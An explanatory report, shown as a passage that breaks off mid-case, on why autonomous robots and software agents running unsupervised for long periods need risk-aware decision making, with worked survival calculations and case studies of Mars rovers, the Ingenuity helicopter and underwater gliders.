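# Why agents that run for long periods without supervision need to reason about risk

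## What are long-term autonomy and risk-aware decision making?

Long-term autonomy is the operation of a robot, vehicle or program for weeks, months or years with little or no human intervention, in an environment that changes and is only partly known. Risk-aware decision making means choosing actions by explicitly considering how likely and how severe the bad outcomes are, as well as the average outcome. Both apply when a machine has to choose between a safer action and a more rewarding one and no person can choose for it.

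*A Risk-Aware Architecture for Resilient Spacecraft Operations* (McGhan, Murray and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this choice with a rover near the rim of a crater. Going close could lead to discoveries at the bottom of the crater, but it raises the chance of losing the rover. In the paper's design, operators on Earth specify beforehand how much risk they accept, and the rover itself uses that to decide whether to approach the rim.

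NASA's Perseverance rover has been on Mars since 2021 and now works along a crater rim. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that it had driven 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026, farther than any other vehicle on another world. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, as Kuthunur notes in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, so a radio signal takes about twelve minutes to get there and nobody can steer the rover in real time. NASA explained in December 2025 that engineers plan each day's activities, but once a drive starts, the rover drives itself. Its software checks up to 15 metres ahead for hazards and picks a path around them, and the rover has covered more than 90% of its journey this way.

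People still make many of the decisions about risk. They mark areas the rover must avoid and set its limits. Verma reports that, after thousands of simulations, the team raised the tilt limit to 24 degrees and cut the clearance required under the rover's belly to 20 centimetres. A fixed limit like this is cruder than what McGhan and colleagues had in mind, because it rules out a tilt of 25 degrees no matter what the rover might find at the top of a slope.

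### Autonomy, automation and agents

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's autonomy as its capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct external guidance. It distinguishes this from classical automation. A factory that uses a welding robot arranges the whole workspace around it, so that few surprises remain and the designers can prepare a response to most of them. A delivery robot or a self-driving car works in places that were not arranged around it. It meets situations, and combinations of tasks and constraints, that nobody could fully list beforehand, and it cannot rely on a person to resolve each one.

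"Autonomous agent" here covers robots, vehicles and software agents. A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by issuing commands, editing files or calling other programs. It might run a command that deletes data, while a rover might get stuck in sand, but both choose actions whose results are uncertain.

Software agents and robots have also become harder to tell apart. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) describes a household system in which a software agent talks to people, remembers their preferences and breaks requests into steps. The agent hands the physical steps to a robot, whose own software handles perception, movement and real-time control. The Perseverance rover has worked in a similar way. On 8 and 10 December 2025, it drove 456 metres along routes that Claude, a language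 model made by Anthropic, had planned from orbital images and slope data. Kuthunur writes that the mission team tested the commands on a detailed simulation of the rover before it moved.

### Weeks, months and years

*Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy*, a 2018 survey by Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, defines long-term autonomy on a time scale of weeks, months or years, but length alone does not make the problem hard. They argue that if the designers have a full model of the robot, and its surroundings are completely known and never change, the challenge reduces to robustness, which means keeping the robot operational for as long as possible. The designers can work out the right behaviour once, and the robot only has to keep producing it. Batteries and worn parts still matter, but the robot has little need to judge new circumstances. For this reason the survey leaves out most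 factory and warehouse robots, although many of them have run for a very long time.

Outside such places, a robot's surroundings change at different speeds. A person walks through its field of view, furniture moves between visits to a room, and over a year plants grow and surfaces wear down. Objects appear that nobody anticipated. The robot's users may also change their minds about what it should do. An estimate of risk that was right when the robot started work can therefore be wrong some months later, even if the robot itself still works perfectly.

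Kunze and colleagues give 28 days as the longest uninterrupted run by a robot in STRANDS, a research project that put mobile robots into offices and care homes. A robot from the company Willow Garage ran for 13 days. For the sea, they give 221 days and 7,400 kilometres. That vehicle was RU27, or the *Scarlet Knight*, an underwater glider that crossed the Atlantic in 2009, though they list it under wave gliders, which ride on the surface. R&D World's *Submersible Robot Glider Crosses Atlantic* identifies it as a Slocum Electric glider.

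RU27 called in more than 1,000 times during the crossing, according to Rutgers University, which ran the mission. That is about once every five hours. Students at Rutgers piloted it and checked the weather and the currents every day. Supervision, in the sense that matters for risk, means that a person watches closely enough to correct a decision before it does harm, so whether RU27 was supervised depends on the decision. Pilots who hear from a glider every few hours can steer it out of an unfavourable current, because the current does its damage slowly, but they can do nothing about a collision at depth between two calls.

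Tests of newer robots often cover much shorter periods. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a learned model for controlling robots, defines reliability as how long a system can run without human intervention, and counts every reset after a timeout and every emergency stop as an intervention. A typical run lasts one hour. That is long enough to show whether small errors build up or the robot gets stuck, but too short to test how it handles changing seasons or worn parts. A good result is therefore weak evidence of long-term autonomy as Kunze and colleagues define it.

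### Hazards and risks

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as loose sand, a pedestrian in the road or a command that deletes data. Risk also takes into account the probability and severity of that harm. The crater rim is a hazard wherever the rover is. The risk of driving along it depends on how likely the wheels are to slip there and on what would be lost in a fall, including all the science a healthy rover would have done afterwards. Engineers have several formulas for combining probability and severity, and these can rank the same two routes differently.

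A known risk is a hazard that the designers or the agent have identified and for which they can estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is and how much harm it could do. Slipping is a known risk for Perseverance, and its software now contains tables of expected slip. Radiation is also a known risk. The rover does some of its work on a processor from the Ingenuity helicopter's base station, which isn't hardened against radiation, and Verma explains that radiation can flip bits in the memory this software needs. Nobody can predict when the next bit will flip, but the risk is still known because the engineers understand what can happen, and they wrote software to protect against it.

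Kunze and colleagues expect long-running robots to meet situations that their designers did not foresee, and to need information from users, maintainers or experts when they do. But an agent can sometimes handle an unforeseen event on its own. In simulation, McGhan and colleagues gave a rover a goal, a map and a limit on the power it could use for each stretch. When it met an obstacle missing from the map, it worked out that it could get round within its limits and drove on. When a motor weakened, it noticed that it could no longer reach the next point on the power allowed, and planned a more conservative route. When the motor failed altogether, it stopped and called its operators. The rover did not need to predict the obstacle, because a detour adds distance and uses more power, and it was already tracking both. This approach would not work for a danger that affects nothing the agent measures.

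An agent may also be unable to avoid a known risk. In October 2025 Teledyne launched Redwing, an underwater glider, on a planned five-year voyage round the world, according to Rutgers University's *In a World First, Autonomous Robot Glider to Circle the Globe*. On 16 January 2026 it surfaced unexpectedly and could not dive again. Rutgers University's *Redwing recovery* reports that the data pointed to an encounter with a large marine animal that damaged the buoyancy system, and that the glider drifted for four months before a passing research ship picked it up. Such encounters are rare, but the predecessor of another glider, RU27, had vanished on a similar trip, and Deep Sea News' *First Atlantic Cross by a Submersible Robot* reports a suspicion that a shark disabled it. Planners can allow for this danger by building a stronger hull or accepting that some gliders will be lost, but it is much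 harder to name a decision that Redwing could have made differently on the day.

### One decision after another

A rover near a crater rim makes a series of choices about where to drive. After each short drive, it looks again and chooses its next move from wherever the last one left it. Theorists call this a sequential decision problem.

The *state* is a description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. Gammelli and colleagues define it as the smallest set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines what happens next, regardless of how the system reached that state. Where chance plays a part, the state determines the probabilities of what happens next. For the rover, it might include position, tilt, battery charge and the condition of each motor. Designers have to decide what to include. Position, heading and speed may be enough for a car in city traffic, but a racing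 car also needs a model of its tyres. If a rover's state contains nothing about the soil, the rover can't account for the risk of sinking into it. An agent usually can't observe its state directly. A satellite receiver, for example, gives a vehicle's position but not its heading, so the vehicle has to work out the rest from other measurements.

An *action* is anything the agent can do to change the state, such as driving forward one metre, stopping or deleting a file. Its result is uncertain. The same command may move a rover the full metre on bedrock but only half a metre in sand. A list of commands drawn up in advance therefore works badly for an unsupervised agent, because the tenth command may be wrong if the first nine did not go as expected. The agent needs a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A simple example is "Drive on, but back out if the wheels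 slip by more than a fifth."

The *horizon* is the length of time, or the number of decisions, over which someone judges a plan. NASA originally planned for the Perseverance rover to drive 20 kilometres. It has extended the mission to roughly the end of 2028, and engineers are testing the driving mechanisms to show that they can cover 100 kilometres or more, according to Geo News' *Nasa's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars* (2026). A short cut over sharp rocks may be the best plan for an afternoon, because wheels seldom wear out that quickly, but it can be a poor plan over 100 kilometres.

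### Worst case, average and in between

*Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey by Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), sorts approaches to uncertainty into worst-case, risk-neutral and risk-aware. An example with invented numbers shows how they differ at the crater. Suppose the route along the edge brings science worth ten ordinary days of work, one such drive in a hundred ends in a fall, and the rover otherwise has 500 working days left.

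A worst-case rover judges each route by the worst thing that could happen on it. It stays away from the edge because it could fall, but it could also get stuck for good on level ground, so if it applies the rule consistently it will hardly drive at all. Akella and colleagues make the same point about a rescue robot, which under a worst-case strategy may find no acceptable path through the rubble and leave the victims waiting.

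A risk-neutral rover chooses the option with the best average outcome. If taking the edge carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 500 days, the average loss is five days. The science is worth ten days, so the rover takes the edge. Akella and colleagues object that choosing this way can expose a robot to unlikely events that end its mission.

A risk-aware rover also considers the small chance of a fall separately. If its operators accept a one in a thousand chance of losing it on this drive, it avoids the edge and looks for a route farther back, where the ground is firmer but the view is poorer. If they accept one in fifty, it goes to the edge. McGhan and colleagues computed routes across a simulated landscape under different risk limits. With a limit of one in a hundred, the path ran very close to the forbidden slopes, and with a limit of one in a million, it stayed much farther from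 them.

The term "risk-aware" also has a narrower use. Akella and colleagues class the probability of failure as a risk-neutral measure, because a probability is a kind of average, and their survey concentrates on measures of how bad the worst few per cent of outcomes are. McGhan and colleagues use the term more widely, and call a rover risk-aware if it keeps its chance of failure under a set limit. This report uses the wider sense.

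A defender of averages could fairly reply that the rover at the edge gave too little weight to its own loss. If the penalty for falling were 2,000 days of science instead of 500, the average would also favor staying away. So part of the disagreement is about the size of the penalty, and a risk-neutral agent can be very cautious if the penalty for disaster is large enough. But someone has to choose that penalty, and a team may find it easier to say what chance of losing its rover it would accept than how many days of science the rover is worth. The average is also most persuasive to someone who can repeat the gamble many times and offset the losses with gains, as the owner of a hundred rovers could at the crater rim. A team with only one rover there has no others to make up for its loss.

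## Why does the risk of failure matter more the longer an agent runs unsupervised?

If a single rover keeps taking the same gamble, it can't continue after its first loss. The longer it runs, the more times it gambles and the less likely it is to survive.

Suppose each task has a probability p of destroying the agent, independently of the others. The agent then survives n tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, the agent has a 99.9% chance of surviving one task, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand, and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand. If some tasks are more dangerous than others, the chance of surviving them all is still the product of the chances of surviving each one. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (2024) uses this rule to plan routes, calculating a robot's chance of reaching any point as the product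 of its chances of surviving each stretch before it.

### Two routes for an inspection robot

In this example with invented numbers, a robot inspects the same plant repeatedly. Its fast route takes 20 minutes and has a 0.1% chance of losing the robot. Its slow route takes 30 minutes and has a 0.01% chance. The operators want the robot to complete as many trips as possible, and nobody can replace it if it is lost.

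To find the average number of completed trips, add up the chances of completing each one. The first counts if the robot survives it, the second if the robot survives both, and so on:

(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ = (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p

The robot has time for 30 fast trips in ten hours. It survives all of them with probability 0.999³⁰, or 0.97043, so on average it completes 999 × 0.02957, or about 29.5, trips. The same calculation gives the other rows.

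| Running time | Route | Trips if nothing goes wrong | Average trips completed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Fast | 30 | 29.5 | 97% |
| 10 hours | Slow | 20 | 20.0 | 99.8% |
| 500 hours | Fast | 1,500 | 776 | 22% |
| 500 hours | Slow | 1,000 | 952 | 90% |

The fast route is clearly better for a day's work, but the slow route is better for three weeks. They are equal at about 315 hours, or 13 days of continuous running, when the robot averages about 611 trips on either route. With no time limit, the robot would average 999 trips before being lost on the fast route and 9,999 on the slow route.

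The operators compare averages, as a risk-neutral planner would, and they put no penalty on losing the robot beyond the trips it then fails to make. Only the horizon differs between the upper and lower halves of the table.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. It can cross a crowd in 10 steps, with a 1% chance of being destroyed, or go around safely in 20. The crowded route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so a planner who looks only one trip ahead sends the robot through the crowd. Over a series of trips, however, the crowded route's average total has lost its lead by the 23rd trip.

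The average can still be a poor guide over a long horizon. Baumann and colleagues also describe a game in which an agent stakes everything it has on each coin toss, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but after two rounds only one of the four equally likely outcomes leaves the agent richer than it began. Over a long game, nearly every player ends up close to zero, while a tiny number of huge winners keep the average high. The average is more reliable for the inspection robot because the results of its trips add up instead of multiplying. A trading program that reinvests all it earns is closer to the coin game.

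The best plan for the inspection robot uses both routes. Near the end of the 500 hours, the robot has few trips left to lose, so speed matters more than safety. If it takes the slow route until 150 hours remain and then switches to the fast one, it averages about 1,014 trips, although its chance of surviving to the end drops to 59%. This plan works only if the end date is firm. If operators extend the mission at hour 450, the robot will already have spent 100 hours taking risks that made sense only because the mission was about to end.

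### Losing everything that comes after

The same accident loses more work in a longer mission. If the robot falls down a shaft in its first hour, the plant loses nearly all 500 hours of inspections, but if the robot falls in the last hour, the plant loses almost none. A mistake that only delays the robot loses about the same amount of time however long the mission is. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

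Irreversible failure is a particular problem for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts a robot with a program learning an Atari game. The game restarts whenever the program loses, so the program has little reason to be careful. A robot that drives off a cliff may be too damaged to learn from the mistake.

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodicity, which here means that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) objects that most physical systems would break before they had explored enough to learn much. It proposes that an agent explore only where it can still return, and tests this on simulated Martian terrain.

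Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, take the objection further. They consider agents guaranteed to end up choosing as well as possible in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They prove that, unless it can find a way to get near-perfect rewards forever, it will with probability 1 either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. An agent stuck in a trap still satisfies the guarantee, because nothing better is available from inside the trap.

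This result applies to agents that run forever and begin by ruling out almost nothing. A rover that starts with a map of steep slopes is in a much better position. The result still shows why an agent can't learn about every fatal hazard from its own experience, and why designers have to supply some of that knowledge beforehand.

### Help that comes too late

Distance sometimes makes supervision impossible. When NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, the descent took 7 minutes and a radio signal took 14 minutes to reach Earth, according to *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014). By the time controllers could learn that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for 7 minutes, whether or not it had landed safely.

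Before the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, operators on Earth had time to discuss whether to adjust the rovers' courses. Ono and colleagues report that the operators decided by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a set threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. A gust of wind during descent leaves no time for such a discussion.

Underwater vehicles have a similar problem at much shorter distances. Kunze and colleagues compare them to spacecraft because water limits communication and nobody can fully map the places where the vehicles work. They cite vehicles that have navigated under ice for days.

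A safety driver in an automated car has no signal delay but still has to notice the hazard, and people are poor at watching for things that rarely happen. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) traces this finding to Mackworth's experiments with radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. Performance on such tasks falls mainly during the first 15 minutes and then levels off. The paper also cites an analysis of one partly automated car whose drivers had to do something only once every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour.

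In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people to watch for road hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. Detection fell steeply between the beginning and end of the drive, by 30% according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reactions slowed. Participants found the task demanding and stressful, even though the car did the driving. The safety operator in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash also had the job of watching the road while the car drove itself.

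Other experiments have found smaller effects. *Mind the road* reports no overall change over time in how people responded to hazards, although responses slowed slightly under automation and stayed steady in manual driving. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), twelve people checked a simulated autopilot's decisions for about 90 minutes. They reacted more slowly after longer waits, but their accuracy, about 90%, did not credibly fall. However, the analysis left out trials with no answer, so changes that participants missed entirely could not lower the accuracy. The longest wait was only 92 seconds, and participants had a break halfway through.

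The person who takes over has to know what to do as well as pay attention. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, which found that as more of a task is automated, routine performance improves but people do worse when they have to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

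Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that software agents produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and that repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described approving actions, or repeatedly asking for a fix, while looking only at whether the final result worked. They also checked more carefully when they thought more was at stake. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it fails when a dangerous command looks routine.

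### When the probabilities change

The case for having the agent calculate risk itself depends on p changing while nobody is there to update it. If p stayed the same, an engineer could work out the inspection robot's best route on the first day and program it in, and the robot would avoid the danger without reasoning about risk.

Wear is the simplest cause. If the robot's brakes wear down so that the slow route's risk rises steadily from 0.01% on the first trip to 0.1% on the thousandth, the robot's chance of surviving 500 hours is about 58%, instead of the 90% the engineer calculated. By the last trip, the slow route is as dangerous as the fast one was at the beginning. A robot that tracks its braking distance could notice this and slow down or ask for maintenance, but a robot that relies on the original figure would have no reason to.

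The surroundings change too, and some of these changes repeat. Kunze and colleagues describe maps that represent daily and other regular patterns, so a robot can predict what a place will be like at a given time. With such a map, the inspection robot might learn to avoid a loading bay when the forklifts are busy. Other changes are harder to separate from noise. Kunze and colleagues warn that deleting something from a map is risky because an observed change may be temporary.

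The designers may also not know p at the start. Baumann and colleagues imagine sending their delivery robot to either a small town or a big city, each with a different chance of the robot being destroyed. A policy that does best on the average of the two may be wrong in both. The robot has to work out where it is and adjust after it is deployed, because nobody could do this for it in advance.

A designer can prepare for some of this with simple rules, such as allowing a longer stopping distance after every hundred hours. That may be enough if the change is predictable and has one cause. Preparing is harder when worn brakes, a wet floor and a new obstacle occur together, because there are soon too many combinations to write a rule for each.

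### Where the argument is weaker

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that every trip carries the same independent risk, which can make a long run look more dangerous than it is. For example, the fast route's 0.1% could be an average over a batch of robots in which one in ten has a weak axle and a 1% chance of a fatal breakdown on each trip, while the rest never fail. An operator who picks a robot at random still faces a 0.1% risk on the first trip. But the chance of surviving 1,500 trips is 90%, not the 22% given by the formula, and the robot completes about 1,360 trips on average, so the fast route beats the slow route's 952. A robot that has already completed several hundred trips probably has a sound axle.

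Dependence between failures can also raise the risk. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that handle objects over many steps, and describes failures that are delayed and build on one another. A robot may misidentify an object early on, complete several steps competently, and fail only when it tries to grip the object. If engineers measure p on short, separate tasks, they will miss errors that carry over from one task to the next.

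Ono and colleagues use a rule that holds however failures are related: the total chance of failure can never exceed the sum of the chances at each step. For a thousand slow trips the sum is 10%, close to the 9.5% that the formula gives. For 1,500 fast trips the sum is 150%, which is useless as a limit because no probability can exceed 100%. Applying the rule also requires the true probability at each step, including whatever earlier mistakes have added to it.

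Many failures are repairable. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets an agent call a person to bring it back from a state it cannot leave on its own, which turns a permanent loss into a delay. In the inspection example, if a technician can always recover the robot, the slow route completes more trips in the long run only when each repair takes more than about 185 hours, or nearly eight days. Repairs in a plant with a workshop take far less time than that, so the fast route is much better there. The slow route would be better if recovery took as long as it did for the glider Redwing, which drifted for four months before a ship collected it.

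An operator with several robots can also tolerate losing some of them. *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (2016) describes how to plan routes that maximise the expected number of places visited by at least one robot, while keeping each robot's chance of survival above a chosen minimum. With such redundancy, an operator could rationally set this minimum quite low.

Finally, p may fall as the agent learns. If the fast route's risk starts at 0.1% and halves every hundred trips, the robot has about an 82% chance of surviving however long it runs, so a small continuing risk does not always lead to disaster. How quickly p falls depends on whether the hazard gives warning. A rover's wheels usually slip a little before it gets stuck, and it can learn from that, but a robot gets no warning before falling down an unmarked shaft. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that lets a mentor explore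 for it, defers to the mentor less and less, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The agent needs a mentor early on, when it knows least.

### Would better hardware or more supervisors do instead?

Better hardware is often the right answer. A guardrail around the shaft would protect the inspection robot more reliably than any amount of planning. If sturdier parts cut the risk on both routes by a factor of ten, the point at which the slow route becomes better moves from about 315 hours to about 3,150, a little over four months. The operators could then take the fast route throughout a two-month job, but the risk would still affect which route they should choose on a job that lasts years.

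McGhan and colleagues list the usual ways of protecting a spacecraft: duplicate parts, shielding, large safety margins and hundreds of preprogrammed reactions. These add weight and complexity, use power, and protect less against uncertain surroundings than against faults in the spacecraft itself. For example, a second motor helps when the first burns out, but not when the rover drives into soft sand.

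Adding supervisors doesn't shorten a 14-minute signal delay. Where people can respond in time, relieving them often helps, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating them to protect their attention. But most of the decline in attention that McWilliams and Ward describe comes in the first 15 minutes, and changing supervisors every 15 minutes would take 2,000 shifts to cover the robot's 500 hours. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* suggests instead that the machine keep watch and bring in a person for the decisions that need one, since machines are better at steady monitoring and people are better at understanding context and adapting to it.

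*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users of software agents let them proceed without approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt them more often. The agents check in more as tasks get more complex. This pattern is consistent with better supervision, though the number of interruptions alone can't show whether people step in at the right moments.

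If a supervisor is to review only the dangerous decisions, something has to pick them out. Fixed rules, such as requiring permission before any deletion, can catch some of them. But a short list of rules will miss hazards that depend on circumstances, such as a familiar command run in the wrong folder, while a long list will leave the supervisor approving hundreds of harmless requests again. An agent that can estimate which of its actions are likely to cause serious harm could ask less often and about the right things, so relying on supervisors still requires some of the reasoning about risk that supervision was meant to replace.

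## How have robots been lost or damaged in space and under ice?

Nobody can go and repair a robot on Mars or under an ice shelf, and its operators usually hear of a problem only after the damage is done. Accidents there therefore give a good idea of what a robot would have had to work out for itself. In the five cases here, people planned each drive, flight or dive and onboard software carried it out, so it matters whether the people or the software made the decision that went wrong.

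### Spirit in soft soil

NASA's Spirit rover landed on Mars in January 2004 for a mission of 90 sols, or Martian days, and was still driving five years later. In April 2009 it was heading south across Gusev crater towards two features named Goddard and von Braun.

The operators knew that soft ground could trap a rover, because Spirit's twin, Opportunity, had already got into similar trouble at Purgatory Dune. They also knew that Spirit had become more vulnerable after its right front wheel stopped working in 2006. In *Spirit Mars Rover Mission* (2010), Arvidson, Bell and colleagues report that the dead wheel made soil-covered slopes hard to climb and caused a lot of slipping. But nobody knew that the rover was approaching the edge of a buried crater, about 8 metres wide and 20 centimetres deep, full of powdery soil. Spaceflight Now reports that the drivers mistook the thin crust over the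 soil for solid ground.

People decided to drive the Mars rover Spirit over the ground where it got stuck, and rover drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote the commands for each drive (Rayl, 2009, *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*). On 23 April, Spirit's three left wheels broke through the crust. In early May the drivers tried a few times to get it out, but it sank deeper and slid until a pointed rock touched its underside. The team then stopped driving for six months and practised escapes with two test rovers on Earth.

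A second wheel failed during the escape attempts that followed. Scientific American reports that Spirit was also badly placed to collect sunlight for the coming winter. It had survived the previous winter by parking on a slope that tilted it towards the sun, but now it couldn't reach one. Its last message came on 22 March 2010. In the *Mars Exploration Rover Spirit End of Mission Report* (2015), Callas attributes the loss to the extreme conditions of the rover's fourth Martian winter. The soil probably contributed indirectly by taking away Spirit's best chance of surviving the cold.

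Rayl concludes that the team could not have avoided the trap, because the crust hid it completely. The crust would also have hidden it from risk-aware software on Spirit. The software could have treated all soil as possibly soft and favored bare rock, but the drivers could have done that too, and had more time to think. The rover's one advantage was that it could react during a drive, for example by stopping as soon as its wheels began to sink. Even this might not have worked well, because Spirit slipped so much on ordinary slopes that a strict limit on slip could have stopped it repeatedly.

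An avoidable mistake is more likely to have happened during the attempts in May, when the danger was clear and the team had days to decide what to do. But Ray Arvidson, the mission's deputy principal investigator, later said that Spirit was still making progress on its last drive until another wheel stalled, so continuing wasn't obviously reckless.

### Curiosity's wheels

NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012 and needed wheels that would last at least 20 kilometres, across the plains and up the lower slopes of Mount Sharp. It weighs nearly five times as much as the earlier rover Spirit, yet the skin of its wheels is only 0.75 millimetres thick, compared with more than 3 millimetres on Spirit. In *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* (2022), Rankin, Patel and colleagues explain that this was the thinnest skin anyone could machine. The designers chose it to save weight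 and reduce the load on the suspension during landing, in effect accepting more fragile wheels for the years of driving afterwards in exchange for a safer landing.

Engineers had seen cracks in the wheels of a test rover before launch, so they had Curiosity photograph its wheels from time to time with the camera on its arm. On sol 34 they found a crack, probably from the landing. On sol 275 they found a few pinholes, and on sol 463, after about 3.7 kilometres more driving, they found medium-sized holes in two of the wheels. The designers had expected the wheels to keep working despite considerable damage, but they had not expected them to wear so fast.

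A team of 13 specialists traced the damage to pointed rocks fixed in the ground, which earlier rovers had not encountered at their landing sites, and to control software that turned all six wheels at the same speed. A wheel climbing over a rock has farther to travel than a wheel on flat ground, so at equal speeds the wheels push and drag one another against the rocks.

People had chosen both the routes and the rule for wheel speeds. Curiosity's fault protection software stops the rover during a drive if it detects or predicts an unsafe state. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues explain in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* that operators set the software's limits for each drive, using images of the ground ahead and the rover's recent performance nearby. But a hole in a wheel was unlikely to trigger these limits, because the wheel still turned and carried its load.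 Two years after the landing, mission managers still saw no effect of the damage on the rover's ability to cross terrain, according to Lakdawalla (2014) in *Curiosity wheel damage*.

Lakdawalla reports that the wheel damage affected operations every day, as well as the choice of path to Mount Sharp. JPL's *Breaks Observed in Rover Wheel Treads* describes better methods of mapping dangerous ground, which planners used to keep the rover away from sharp rocks. JPL also wrote software that adjusts each wheel's speed to the ground beneath it, which went into regular use on sol 1678, in 2017.

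Operators also began to photograph the full surface of every wheel, and by 2021 they did this once a kilometre. One inspection took nearly two hours of the rover's time, and analysts then needed one to two weeks to measure the cracks. Tests on Earth showed that a raised tread is at risk of breaking once cracks run through at least 70% of the skin on both sides of it, measured from the wheel's inner edge to a stiffening ring. By August 2021 four treads had broken, but the rover had covered more than 26 kilometres. It was still driving on these wheels after 14 years, according to BGR's *New Image Shows What 14 Years Of Driving Has Done*.

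Software that assessed each drive separately would have had little chance of preventing this damage, because no single rock threatened the rover. Even software that planned years ahead would have needed to know how much each kind of ground damages a wheel, and nobody had good figures for that before Curiosity reached these rocks. It would have used the same wrong numbers as the designers, which is a case of model error. Once the engineers had measured the damage, they could weigh the risks on Earth, because wheels wear out over months and waiting a day for instructions does little harm. The new speed control runs on the rover, but it reacts to the ground under each wheel without estimating risk.

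### Ingenuity's last flight

The Ingenuity helicopter travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover for a test of up to five flights over 30 days, but it made 72 flights in almost three years. Flight 71 ended in an emergency landing. According to JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024), the team planned Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, as a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter was.

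Ingenuity worked out its position and speed by tracking rocks and other ground features with a camera that pointed straight down. Engineers had designed this system for flat, pebbly ground, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). On Flight 70, it crossed a field of sand ripples, which NASA's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* describes as the widest stretch of nearly featureless ground the helicopter had flown over.

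The operators had two warnings. SpaceNews reports that Ingenuity began having trouble navigating on Flight 70, though the trouble was still within the range seen on earlier flights, and that navigation problems caused the emergency landing on Flight 71. Ingenuity landed with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times its design limit, but showed no apparent damage.

People decided to fly Ingenuity again, and the helicopter controlled the flight itself. It climbed 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about the same moment, its navigation system stopped finding enough features to track, and the helicopter hit the ground while moving sideways at high speed. Investigators think the impact, on the slope of a ripple, most likely tipped the helicopter so sharply that all four rotor blades snapped about a third of the way from the tip. They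 cannot be sure of the order of events, and fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71 may instead have broken the blades just before touchdown.

Once the helicopter had started descending, better reasoning about risk could have done very little, because the helicopter had to land and needed the speed estimate it had just lost to do so safely. The emergency landing on Flight 71 had the same weakness, since it was a fallback for bad navigation that itself relied on good navigation.

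The two flights before Flight 72 left more room for a different decision. Onboard software could have detected that it was tracking fewer and fewer features, and turned the helicopter back towards rockier ground while it could still estimate its speed. Onboard software is well placed to make this decision because it has the information during the flight, whereas the operators get it afterwards. By Flight 72, however, Ingenuity was already standing among the ripples, and a vertical hop would bring it down among them again. The operators could accept that risk or give up flying. The electronics survived the crash and kept recording the weather, so the operators lost little more than they would have by giving up flying.

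The investigators recommended navigation systems that can cope with ground that has few features.

### Autosub2 under the Fimbul ice shelf

In February 2005 a British research ship took Autosub2, an autonomous underwater vehicle, to the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica. The vehicle was to travel 25 kilometres under the floating ice, moving up and down to measure the water, and then return close below the ice to map its underside. According to Nicholls's *JR097 Cruise Report*, the scientists had hoped to work at another ice shelf, but sea ice blocked the way. It helped that they already knew the shape of the space beneath Fimbul fairly well.

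In open water, a vehicle with a serious fault can rise to the surface and report its position, as Griffiths and Trembanis explain in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*. Autosub2 would be unable to surface under some 250 metres of ice, so its operators began with four trials in open water. On the first, they loaded the wrong version of the vehicle's instructions, and it headed north until it reached a time limit and surfaced. After the trials, it completed one full mission under the ice. Its estimate of its own position drifted by 400 metres on that mission, or 0.8% of the distance travelled, when the operators had expected 0.2%.

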